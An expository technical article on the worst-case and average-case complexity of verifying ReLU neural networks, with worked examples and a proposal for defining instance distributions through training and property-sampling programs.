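# Defining the instance distribution for average-case hardness of neural network verification

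## Neural network verification and its worst-case hardness

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set. Testing checks only finitely many inputs, whereas a proof can cover every point in a continuous region. Such proofs are needed mainly in safety-critical engineering. For example, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other properties, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. In general the problem is NP-complete, so few researchers expect an algorithm that solves every case quickly. Verification programs can nevertheless determine whether the condition holds for many trained networks, and no known theorem explains why.

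The networks are mostly ReLU networks, which are functions built in layers. Each hidden unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer takes a weighted sum without applying a ReLU. The resulting function is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is a linear function plus a constant within each region.

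A verification instance consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output. In the simplest form, the allowed inputs fill a box, with lower and upper limits for each input, and the condition compares a single output with a threshold. The instance is safe if every allowed input meets the condition. Otherwise it is unsafe, and each allowed input that breaks the condition is called a violation. The best-known example is the robustness of an image classifier. The box contains every image in which each pixel differs from that of a given picture by at most a small amount. The output is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one, and it must stay below zero. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, point out that checking robustness is exactly the question of whether some point of a box reaches a bad output region.

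A verifier is sound if it never answers "safe" for an unsafe instance, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Certifying an instance means proving it safe, not just failing to find a violation. These definitions, like the complexity theory below, assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers round, however, and Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) warn in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many proofs that assume exact arithmetic.

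### A network with two hidden units

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden units that receive

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 2 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The output is y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), and the condition is y ≤ 4.5.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, passes lower and upper bounds through the network one layer at a time. Here z₁ lies between 0 and 4, and z₂ between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, the first unit lies between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 6. Since 6 exceeds 4.5, this bound does not prove the property. It does not establish a violation either, because no input produces the value 6: the first unit reaches 4 only when both inputs are 1, and the second reaches 2 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds each unit separately and ignores that both depend on the same inputs.

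The first unit's input z₁ is never negative inside the box, so ReLU(z₁) = z₁. The second unit is unstable, meaning that its input z₂ can be positive or negative inside the box. A better bound replaces ReLU(z₂) with the straight line that lies above it between −2 and 2, which is (z₂ + 2)/2. Then y is at most x₁ + x₂ + 2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, or 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 3. The maximum of this expression on the box is 5, which is a tighter bound than 6 but still too large.

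Splitting on the sign of z₂ proves that y never exceeds 4. If z₂ ≥ 0, the second unit outputs z₂ and y = 2x₁ + 2, which is at most 4. If z₂ ≤ 0, the second unit outputs zero and y = x₁ + x₂ + 2, which is also at most 4. Every allowed input falls under one of these cases, so the instance is safe.

Branch and bound applies this procedure repeatedly. The verifier computes a quick upper bound on the output. If the bound is below the threshold, the verifier closes the case. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron, splits the case in two and computes new bounds in each half. Once no unstable neuron remains, the network is linear on what is left of the box, and linear programming finds the exact maximum in polynomial time. The method is therefore complete, but each split can double the number of cases, so k unstable neurons can lead to 2ᵏ cases. That is about a million for k = 20 and about 2 × 10⁹⁰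 for k = 300, the number of ReLUs in each of the aircraft networks.

The upper bound is 2ᵏ, but real searches often stay far below it. Katz and colleagues use as a running example a network with one input x and two hidden units whose output always equals its input, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. For x between −1 and 1 both units are unstable, which gives four combinations, but two of them occur only at x = 0 and a verifier can safely ignore them. On the aircraft networks, they found that their algorithm could disregard many of the ReLUs during the search, while general-purpose solvers that split on every ReLU did show exponential growth. According to Manino and colleagues, today's most effective tools combine branch and bound with linear bounds that an optimiser tightens, and for robustness they can handle networks with more than a million neurons. This is possible because the number of unstable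 neurons matters more than the total, and most neurons keep one sign throughout a small enough box. The field holds a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered in 2025, on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks.

A faster way to settle unsafe instances is to search directly for a violation. Suppose the condition on the two-unit network were y ≤ 3.5. A gradient-based attack starts at an allowed input and uses backpropagation, as in training, to compute how the output changes with each input coordinate. It then takes a step in the direction that increases the output and moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge. If the attack starts at x₁ = −0.5, x₂ = 0.5, then y = 2 and the output increases with both coordinates. With steps of 0.5 in each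 coordinate, it passes through (0, 1), where y = 3, and (0.5, 1), where y = 3.5, and arrives at (1, 1), where y = 4. Anyone can confirm that this last point violates the condition by running the network on it once.

An attack's failure to find a violation does not prove that the network satisfies the condition. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 0.5 and the output must be at most 0.8. An attack that starts at 0.2 and moves in the direction that increases the output stops at 0.5, so it misses the violation at −1, where the output is 1. Random restarts help here, but in a network with thousands of inputs no feasible number of restarts covers the input box.

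### Worst-case results

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if both hold. In verification, the answer is "yes" when a violation exists. Certification, the complementary problem of deciding whether no violation exists, is coNP-complete. So unless NP equals coNP, no proof format gives every safe instance a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time.

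Katz and colleagues stated the NP-completeness result in 2017 and argued for it by a reduction from 3-SAT. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true-or-false variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". If true is 1 and false is 0, negation is 1 − x, and the "or" of three values is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which equals 1 if any of them is 1. The formula then becomes a network that adds up the clause values, with the condition that its output equal the number of clauses.

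However, the network's real inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, an expanded version of their *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), showed that the original device for excluding these values accepts all of them. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the proof of membership in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed a violating input as the certificate without showing that one with a short description always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active neurons, because linear programming can then check in polynomial time whether a matching violating input exists. It also follows that verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded.

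Their simplest hard networks have one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network computes

f(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − aⱼ − bⱼ − cⱼ),

where aⱼ, bⱼ and cⱼ are the three entries of clause j, each either a variable x or its negation 1 − x. Two ReLUs produce each absolute value, so the hidden layer has 2n + m units. Over inputs between 0 and 1 the first sum reaches its maximum, n/2, only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum takes something away for each clause that the assignment fails to satisfy. Hence f reaches n/2 if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment, and the instance "f(x) stays below n/2 on the whole box" is safe exactly when the formula has none. Nor do the particular weights matter much. Sälzer and Lange proved the problem NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, any one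 positive number and any one negative number.

In these constructions each variable of the formula has its own input, which leaves open whether networks with few inputs and narrow layers are easier to verify. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (October 2026), Bournez, Cohen and colleagues proved that verification is still NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons in each hidden layer, provided the number of layers can grow. They encode an assignment as one real number, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. The unused digits leave gaps in which the continuous function computed by a ReLU network can change gradually, whereas in ordinary binary the first digit jumps at ½. Successive layers extract the digits and evaluate the clauses. Another subnetwork, two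 neurons wide and repeated once per variable, outputs zero only very near the 2ⁿ numbers that encode assignments of n variables, so the output condition can exclude all other inputs. At width 1 the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Widths 2 and 3 remain open when the input can be any number between 0 and 1.

Bounding the depth and the number of inputs together does make verification easier. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer that runs in time polynomial in the number of neurons when the number of inputs is constant. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, treat networks of any depth. A network with ℓ layers (counting the output layer), at most n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs has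 at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions. An algorithm can list them all and solve a linear program on each. This is feasible for a controller with three inputs and one hidden layer, where the exponent is 3, but for a classifier of 28-by-28-pixel images the exponent is 784 even with one hidden layer.

These hardness theorems all have the same logical form. A reduction takes an arbitrary formula and builds a network from it, with weights chosen so that the output counts satisfied clauses. A polynomial-time verifier for all networks would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. The theorems imply nothing about trained networks, whose weights are set by gradient descent to fit data. Sälzer and Lange describe the networks from the basic reduction as "a very specific class", though they correctly add that practical networks easily meet the structural requirements for hardness. This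 means that restricting networks to a single hidden layer or to simple weights does not remove the worst case. Hard networks may still be rare among those with one hidden layer, and the theorems would hold even if a verifier succeeded on all but one in a billion of the networks that people train.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness only separates polynomial time from everything slower. For sharper lower bounds, complexity theorists relied for a quarter of a century on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT on n variables needs time 2^(cn). In October 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential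 Time Refutation* (2026) as 2 raised to a power of order n·log log n/√(log n), ignoring a polynomial factor. This exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n, but only slightly.

Verification is still NP-complete, because that result never depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new algorithm is far from polynomial, and P versus NP remains open. However, Froese and colleagues relied on the hypothesis when they called the region-listing algorithm "essentially optimal", and that claim has lost its support. Their argument uses cliques, which are sets of vertices in a graph that are all connected to one another. From a graph whose vertices have k colours, they construct a network with one hidden layer and k inputs. Its maximum is k + k(k−1)/2 if the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour, and is smaller by at least 1 otherwise. A verifier whose exponent grew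 more slowly than the number of inputs would therefore find cliques of size k in time n^(o(k)), where the exponent grows more slowly than k. The hypothesis ruled that out. Without it the optimality claim is unproven, but it could still be true. As Computational Complexity notes, the failure of the hypothesis does not refute the statements derived from it, and no faster algorithm for this clique problem has come out of the refutation.

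Part of the result holds under FPT ≠ W[1], the standard assumption of parameterized complexity, which follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis but could hold even if that hypothesis is false. Froese and colleagues also proved that verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d. Under FPT ≠ W[1], therefore, no algorithm can run in time f(d) multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size, for any function f. This does not rule out an exponent such as √d, but a stronger assumption recovers the full bound. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, discusses Stefan Szeider's proposal to adopt the hardness of a clique problem on a k-by-k grid as a hypothesis. This again excludes time n^(o(k)) for finding cliques, and the reduction of Froese and colleagues carries the bound over to verification.

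Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not refute. It is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. They also show how to transfer such a bound along a reduction, and their theorem applies directly to the one-layer network above because its 2n + m ReLUs are proportional in number to the size of the formula. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no verifier can handle every network with k ReLUs in time 2^(k^(1−ε)), up to a polynomial factor. If the hypothesis holds, the exponent in branch and bound's 2ᵏ can therefore be reduced in the worst case only by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of k.

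The refutation changes nothing yet for anyone running a verifier. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that methods of this type begin to save time on general 3-SAT at about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. A faster 3-SAT algorithm also does not automatically give a faster verifier. Fortnow observes that the 3-SAT algorithm brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT introduces too many variables. Translating a network's arithmetic into true-or-false variables would probably also introduce too many.

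Neither the old lower bounds nor the new algorithms are relevant to the networks that are verified in practice. Claiming that those networks are typically easy or typically hard to verify requires a definition of "typical". It could refer to networks that a particular training procedure produces from random starting weights, or to untrained networks with random weights. The property being verified matters as much as the network. A small enough box of inputs around a picture usually makes the instance safe and quick to certify, while a large box around the same picture contains so many violations that the first attack finds one. Average-case complexity theory studies such claims by starting from a probability distribution over instances, but there is no agreement on which distribution to use for neural network verification.

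## What an average-case claim must specify

An average-case claim is about a problem and a rule for drawing its instances at random. The theory of such pairs begins with Leonid Levin's *Average Case Complete Problems* (1986). Researchers had little hope of solving NP-complete problems fast in the worst case and were looking for algorithms that are fast on average. They found such algorithms for some problems but not others, and Levin wanted a way to identify the problems that are hard on average. NP-completeness does not distinguish these problems, because two problems can both be NP-complete although only one is quick to solve on most instances that arise in practice, as Impagliazzo observes in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995).

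*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) defines a distributional problem as a pair (L, D). L is the set of instances with the answer "yes", and D is a sequence of probability distributions D₁, D₂, …, one for each instance size. For verification, L can be the set of unsafe instances, which keeps the problem in NP. Dₙ then assigns a probability to each network-property pair of size n.

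Levin used a single distribution over instances of every length. In his version of the uniform distribution, the probability that a string has length n is roughly proportional to 1/n², so most draws are short. If the proportion were exact, 61% of draws would have length 1. A separate distribution for each size allows a claim about a random instance of size n, for every n. This suits verification better, because the main concern is how difficulty grows with the network's size.

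### Average polynomial time

A polynomial bound on the mean running time over Dₙ is a bad definition of "easy on average", although it is the obvious one. Bogdanov and Trevisan show that changing the machine can make a polynomial mean exponential. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every string of n bits except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the uniform distribution the exceptional string has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so it adds 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1 to the mean, which is about n² + 1. If a second machine needs t² steps to simulate t steps of the first, the exceptional string adds 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ. The mean is then exponential, although the algorithm still runs in polynomial time on every other string.

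| n | Mean time, first machine | Mean time, second machine | Mean square root of the time, first machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 11,000 | 10.02 |
| 30 | 901 | 1.07 × 10⁹ | 30.00 |
| 50 | 2,501 | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 50.00 |

Worst-case polynomial time does not depend on such details of the machine, and an average-case version should not either. The median running time meets this requirement but is too lenient. An algorithm that takes polynomial time on 70% of the instances and exponential time on the other 30% has a polynomial median, but few people would call it efficient. Using a higher percentile would still leave the threshold arbitrary.

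Levin fixes this by bounding the mean of a power of the running time. An algorithm with running time t runs in average polynomial time if, for some constant ε > 0, the mean of t^ε over Dₙ is at most a constant times n. On the first machine, ε = ½ works because the square root of the time is n on the ordinary strings and 2^(n/2) on the exceptional one, so its mean is about n + 2^(−n/2), as in the last column of the table. On the second machine, ε = ¼ gives the same mean, because (t²)^¼ = t^½. In general, if a change of machine turns t into t^c, dividing ε by c restores the bound. The algorithm that is exponential on 30% of the instances does not meet this definition for any ε, because the mean of t^ε is at least 0.3 × 2^(εn).

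Levin's condition is equivalent to requiring that, for some ε > 0 and some polynomial p, the probability that the algorithm's running time t is at least T be at most p(n)/T^ε for every n and T. The bound follows from Levin's condition by Markov's inequality, which says that t^ε is at least T^ε with probability at most E[t^ε]/T^ε. An algorithm that meets this condition takes polynomial time on all but a fraction 1/n of the instances, and time n^(O(log n)) on all but a fraction 1/n^(log n).

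Average polynomial time is a much stricter requirement than being fast on most instances. Suppose that, at every size n, a verifier needed 2ⁿ steps on one instance in a million. The mean of t^ε would be at least 2^(εn)/10⁶, which is exponential for every ε > 0, so the verifier would not run in average polynomial time. Instances that take exponential time are acceptable only if their probability is exponentially small.

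### Verifiers with a timeout

In practice, nobody lets a verifier run for 2ⁿ steps. Average-case complexity theory accounts for this with errorless heuristics, which are algorithms that return either the right answer or "don't know". The failure probability of an errorless heuristic is the probability that it returns "don't know" on a random instance from Dₙ.

A sound verifier with a timeout is an errorless heuristic. Its "safe" answers are correct because it is sound, it can support each "unsafe" answer with a violation, and it returns "don't know" if time runs out. An incomplete method such as interval arithmetic also qualifies if it returns "don't know" whenever its bound is too loose. For errorless heuristics, it does not matter whether the problem is certification, which is coNP-complete, or the search for violations, which is NP-complete, because swapping "yes" and "no" turns an errorless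 heuristic for one into an errorless heuristic for the other.

A single timeout gives one failure probability, but average polynomial time corresponds to a family of timeouts, called an errorless heuristic scheme. The user chooses any failure probability δ, and the scheme must achieve it in time polynomial in n/δ. Bogdanov and Trevisan, who use this term, prove that such a scheme exists exactly when some algorithm runs in average polynomial time. Stopping that algorithm after (p(n)/δ)^(1/ε) steps gives the scheme, because the probability that it is still running is then at most δ. Conversely, running the scheme with δ = ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on until it gives an answer yields an algorithm that runs in average polynomial time.

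Suppose p(n) = n and ε = ½. At n = 1,000, a failure probability of 1% requires a timeout of (1,000/0.01)² = 10¹⁰ steps, and 0.1% requires 10¹² steps. Each tenfold reduction in failures makes the timeout 100 times longer. Solving 99% of the instances within one timeout doesn't establish that a verifier has this property, because the remaining 1% might need twice as long or might need longer than anyone can wait.

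The theory also covers algorithms that may be wrong. A heuristic with error probability δ always gives an answer, which is wrong with probability at most δ on a random instance. For example, a program might run a gradient-based attack and answer "safe" if the attack finds nothing. Its error probability is the probability that a random instance is unsafe but the attack fails. The user cannot tell which "safe" answers are wrong.

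Random 3-SAT shows how much these standards can differ. Choose 10n clauses at random on n variables. A fixed assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ × (7/8)^(10n), or about 0.526ⁿ. At n = 100 this is less than 10⁻²⁷, so a program that answers "unsatisfiable" without reading the formula is almost never wrong. But an errorless heuristic must prove that the given formula is unsatisfiable. The best polynomial-time method that Bogdanov and Trevisan report requires more than about n^1.5 clauses. They also cite a theorem of Ben-Sasson and Wigderson that most formulas with well below n^1.5 clauses have only exponentially long refutations in resolution, a standard proof system for satisfiability. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that no efficient method exists when the number of clauses is proportional to n.

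Sälzer and Lange's reduction turns each of these formulas into a verification instance whose network has one hidden layer of 12n units. Almost every instance is safe, so an algorithm that is allowed to err can answer "safe" every time. If Feige's conjecture is true, verification on this distribution is hard for algorithms that must never err. A claim that verification is easy on average must therefore state whether the algorithm may err.

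### Samplers, reductions and complete problems

A theory that allowed every distribution would add nothing to worst-case complexity, because average-case and worst-case hardness coincide under one contrived distribution. Levin therefore considered only distributions computable in polynomial time, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the total probability of all instances up to any given one in a fixed order. Networks whose weights are independent and take a few values with known probabilities have such a distribution, because the probability of a network is the product of the probabilities of its weights.

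A distribution is samplable if a randomised polynomial-time program can output instances with the right probabilities. Every computable distribution is samplable, because a program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and use binary search to find the instance at which the cumulative probability passes it. The converse is probably false. For example, the output of a pseudorandom generator is easy to sample, but an efficient way to compute the probability of a given output would make it possible to distinguish the generator's output from random strings. Bogdanov and Trevisan report an argument that any distribution occurring in nature should be samplable. For trained networks, samplability is a more useful requirement than computability, because anyone can run the training program, whereas the probability that it produces a particular list of weights is very hard to compute.

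To transfer average-case difficulty from one distributional problem to another, a reduction has to preserve more than the answers. Suppose that a polynomial-time function f maps instances of (L, D) to instances of (L′, D′). First, x must be in L exactly when f(x) is in L′. Second, for some polynomial p and every instance y of the second problem,

(probability that f(x) = y when x comes from Dₙ) ≤ p(n) × (probability of y under D′).

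Under the domination condition, if an algorithm for the second problem fails on a set of probability δ under D′, the instances that f maps into this set have probability at most p(n) × δ under Dₙ. An algorithm that rarely fails on the second problem therefore gives one that rarely fails on the first. Without domination, f could send typical instances of the first problem to the rare instances on which the algorithm for the second fails.

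The worst-case proofs for verification violate this condition if the target distribution draws weights at random. Take formulas with 10 variables and 50 clauses, each clause chosen from the 960 possible ones. Sälzer and Lange's reduction produces a network with 10 inputs and 70 hidden units, and each of the 700 weights between them is −1, 0 or 1. There are 960⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁹, such networks. If D′ chooses each of the 700 weights at random from the same three values, there are 3⁷⁰⁰, or about 10³³⁴, possibilities. The reduction's networks then have a total probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁸⁵, so a verifier could fail on all of them without noticeably changing its failure probability. The mismatch grows exponentially with the number of variables, so no polynomial p can compensate for it.

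An NP problem with a distribution is complete if every NP problem with a permitted distribution reduces to it under these rules. Levin's example is a tiling puzzle. Each tile is a square with a letter at every corner, and tiles can be joined where their letters match. An instance specifies the legal tiles and a starting string of tiles, each chosen at random from those that match the previous one. The task is to extend the string to an n-by-n square. If some algorithm solves this puzzle in average polynomial time, every NP problem with a computable distribution has such an algorithm.

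The proof must map instances whose distribution may be very uneven to puzzle instances that are close to uniform, which is difficult. In Bogdanov and Trevisan's version, the reduction first compresses each instance x into a code of at most 1 + log₂(1/Dₙ(x)) bits. An instance with probability 1/1,000 has a code of at most 10 bits, and a uniformly random 10-bit string equals any given 10-bit code with probability 1/1,024. Likely instances therefore get short codes, which are also likely under the uniform distribution, so domination holds. Impagliazzo and Levin extended the completeness result to all samplable distributions in 1990.

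Complete problems of this kind are artificial. Bogdanov and Trevisan acknowledge that the theory yields few results about natural problems with natural distributions, and random 3-SAT is not known to be complete. For trained networks, the obstacle is again domination. A reduction would have to produce networks that training also produces with comparable probability, but the worst-case proofs use weights chosen to encode a formula.

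### Why worst-case hardness does not settle the average case

NP-hardness is not known to imply hardness on average for any samplable distribution, so the worst-case theorems do not by themselves guarantee that difficult samplable distributions of networks exist. Impagliazzo gave the name Heuristica to a possible world in which some NP problems are intractable in the worst case, but all of them are easy on average for every samplable distribution. Hard instances exist there, but finding them is intractable. In his example, a teacher trying to stump the young Gauss might need a week to find a problem that Gauss cannot solve in a day. In Heuristica, every worst-case hardness theorem about verification would be true, but every polynomial-time training procedure would still produce networks that are easy to verify on average.

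Impagliazzo's example of a remaining problem in Heuristica closely resembles verification. A chip designer wants the smallest circuit that computes a given function and needs an algorithm to check candidates. Checking a candidate is a coNP problem, like certification, because a single input with the wrong output refutes it. The algorithm would work on most circuits, "but you don't really care about most circuits". The designer cares about minimal ones. Finding those may take exponential time, and if it does, the guarantee for samplable distributions does not apply to them.

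The direct way to rule out Heuristica would be a reduction that solves any instance by solving random ones. Such reductions exist for some problems outside NP. Feigenbaum and Fortnow discuss the example of the permanent of a matrix in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* (1993). The permanent is a polynomial of low degree d in the matrix's entries. To compute it for a matrix x over a large enough finite field, choose a random matrix c and evaluate the permanent at x + zc for d + 1 different nonzero values of z. Each of these matrices is uniformly random on its own. The d + 1 results determine a polynomial in z, and its value at z = 0 is the permanent of x. An algorithm that is right on almost all matrices therefore gives a randomised algorithm for every matrix.

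Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that no NP-complete problem has a reduction of this kind that chooses all its random instances in one go, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes built on top of NP, and most researchers believe that each level is larger than the one below.

Their proof applies to verification as follows. Suppose that such a reduction exists and uses 10 random instances. A prover wants to convince a sceptical checker that a given network is safe. The checker runs the reduction 9,000 times and sends all 90,000 random instances to the prover, who must identify the unsafe ones and supply a violation for each. The prover can lie only by calling an unsafe instance safe, because a safe instance has no violation to supply. The checker knows in advance how many unsafe instances to expect at each of the 10 positions, because this depends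 only on the size of the network. It rejects if the prover's count at any position is more than 600 below the expected number.

If the given network is unsafe, the prover must lie at least once in almost every run, so it lies about 900 times at one of the positions. To escape detection, the number of unsafe instances at that position would have to exceed its expected value by about 300, which is more than six standard deviations, so the checker is almost never fooled. All safe instances would then have short interactive proofs, and so would every problem in coNP. The polynomial hierarchy is known to collapse to its third level in that case.

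This argument requires the random instances to have the same distribution whatever the original instance is. If the distribution can depend on the given network, the checker no longer knows how many unsafe instances to expect. *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2005) removes this requirement by letting the checker estimate that number. The checker hides one of the reduction's instances among many ordinary random ones, so the prover cannot tell where a lie would be useful. The theorem covers every reduction whose queries are fixed in advance and which works with any algorithm that solves the average-case problem, for any samplable distribution. If such a reduction from an NP-complete problem existed, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

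Two kinds of reduction remain possible: those that choose later questions based on earlier answers, and those that use the average-case algorithm's code as well as its answers. The first kind has produced results for lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai showed that if one lattice problem is hard in the worst case, then a related problem is hard for random instances. But the worst-case problem is in both NP and coNP, so it is unlikely to be NP-hard. *New connections between derandomization, worst-case complexity and average-case complexity* (Gutfreund and Ta-Shma, 2006) starts from the worst-case hardness of NP and a mild further assumption, but derives average-case hardness only for a problem in a class slightly above NP, in which nondeterministic machines may run for quasi-polynomial time.

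The question is still open. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, consider it for the whole polynomial hierarchy, which has to be settled first because an answer for NP would imply one for the hierarchy. The best result so far, proved by Shuichi Hirahara in 2021, is that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then each also has a worst-case algorithm that runs in time 2^(O(n/log n)), which is far from polynomial. Goldberg and colleagues proved that closing this gap is equivalent to a statement about estimating the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. They also showed that no proof can close the gap if it would still hold when every algorithm could call the same arbitrary subroutine, which rules out many standard techniques.

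The NP-completeness of verification is therefore not evidence, even indirectly, about how hard typical networks are to verify. Any claim about typical networks has to start by specifying a particular distribution.

### What a claim about verification must fix

For verification, these definitions amount to five choices.

- A size parameter n. It could be the number of hidden units, the number of weights or the number of bits needed to write the instance down. The claim must also fix how depth, width, number of inputs and numerical precision change as n grows, because the worst-case results depend strongly on them.
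- A sampler for networks: a program that takes n and random bits and outputs a network. It has to run in polynomial time if the theorems about samplable distributions are to apply.
- A sampler for properties, which chooses the allowed inputs and the output condition. It may need to see the network, for example if it chooses the size of the box according to how the network behaves near a picture.
- The permitted failure. The claim must state whether the algorithm may be wrong or only answer "don't know", and how often. A constant 1%, a fraction 1/n and a fraction that the user can choose lead to different claims. If the verifier uses random restarts, the claim also has to keep the randomness of the instance apart from the verifier's own.
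- The time bound: a fixed polynomial in n, average polynomial time or something slower.

The way properties are sampled can determine how many instances need case splitting, even when the network is fixed. For example, the output of the network with two hidden units never exceeds 4 on its box. If the condition is y ≤ c, with c drawn uniformly from 0 to 10, interval arithmetic certifies the 40% of instances where c is at least 6. The straight-line bound is enough when c is between 5 and 6. The 40% of instances where c is below 4 are unsafe, and the gradient-based attack finds a violation. The verifier has to split into cases only for the 10% where c is between 4 and 5. That share falls to 1% if c is uniform between 0 and 100, and rises to 100% if c is uniform between 4 and 5.

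An overall failure rate can hide failure on the safe instances. Suppose that 95% of the instances are unsafe and an attack solves all of them, while the verifier certifies none of the safe ones. The overall failure probability is only 5%, but the verifier is useless for certification. A claim about certification should therefore bound the failure probability among the safe instances.

A complete claim might be: "For networks with n hidden units that training procedure P produces, and boxes of radius r around random test pictures, some errorless heuristic runs in time n³ and answers 'don't know' with probability at most 1/n." This is precise enough to prove or refute. A single algorithm that meets these bounds would prove it. The corresponding hardness claim is much harder to establish, because it covers every algorithm that runs within the time bound, including those nobody has invented yet.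 Impagliazzo makes a similar point that studies of particular algorithms show how those algorithms perform but leave open how hard the problem inherently is. If today's verifiers time out on some family of networks, those networks may be inherently hard to verify, or the verifiers may be inadequate.

The claim "verification is easy in practice" has no size parameter. If it refers to a benchmark, the set of instances is finite, and a program could solve them all by looking up stored answers in a table. "Polynomial time" is meaningless for a finite set, so the claim can only describe how particular programs performed on particular instances. A claim about how difficulty scales must specify how the benchmark extends to larger networks, and different extensions could lead to opposite answers.

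The phrase "in practice" leaves both the network sampler and the property sampler undefined. The networks might be those that companies deploy, those that researchers publish or those that people submit to a verifier, and people probably tend to submit networks they expect a verifier to handle. Impagliazzo warns that the distributions that arise in practice are often difficult to characterise, so an analysis for a "nice" distribution may not apply to them. The properties are also undefined. Someone who checks tiny boxes around test pictures and someone who looks for the largest safe box may reach opposite conclusions about the same network.

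The word "easy" doesn't specify the other two items. Suppose a verifier takes n² steps on 95% of instances of every size n and 2ⁿ steps on the rest. It is then an errorless heuristic with failure probability 5%, and its median running time is polynomial, but it does not run in average polynomial time. Two people who agree on all of this could still disagree on whether verification is easy. An engineer who can retrain a network whenever the verifier times out may be content with 95%, while a regulator who has to approve one particular network needs to know how long the verifier takes on the other 5%.

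Complexity theory has standard conventions for two of the five choices, the time bound and the permitted failure. The samplers have to come from machine learning. A training run is an obvious candidate for the network sampler, since it is a program that turns random bits into a network.

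## Training runs as a source of verification instances

The random bits of a training run determine the starting weights, the order of the training examples and any other random choices. The training program fixes the rest of the pipeline (the architecture, the data and the optimiser). A second program reads the trained network and further random bits and outputs a property, for example by picking a test image and defining a box of inputs around it.

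Call these programs Train and Prop. For each size n, let r and s be uniformly random strings whose lengths are polynomial in n. An instance is a triple x = (N, B, c) with

N = Train(n; r) and (B, c) = Prop(n; N, s),

where N is a network with rational weights, B is a box of allowed inputs and c is a threshold that the output must stay below. The set L of unsafe instances contains every triple for which some point z in B has N(z) ≥ c. The distribution is

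Dₙ(x) = (number of pairs (r, s) that produce x) ÷ (number of all pairs (r, s)).

The pair (L, D) is a distributional problem, and D is samplable if both programs run in polynomial time.

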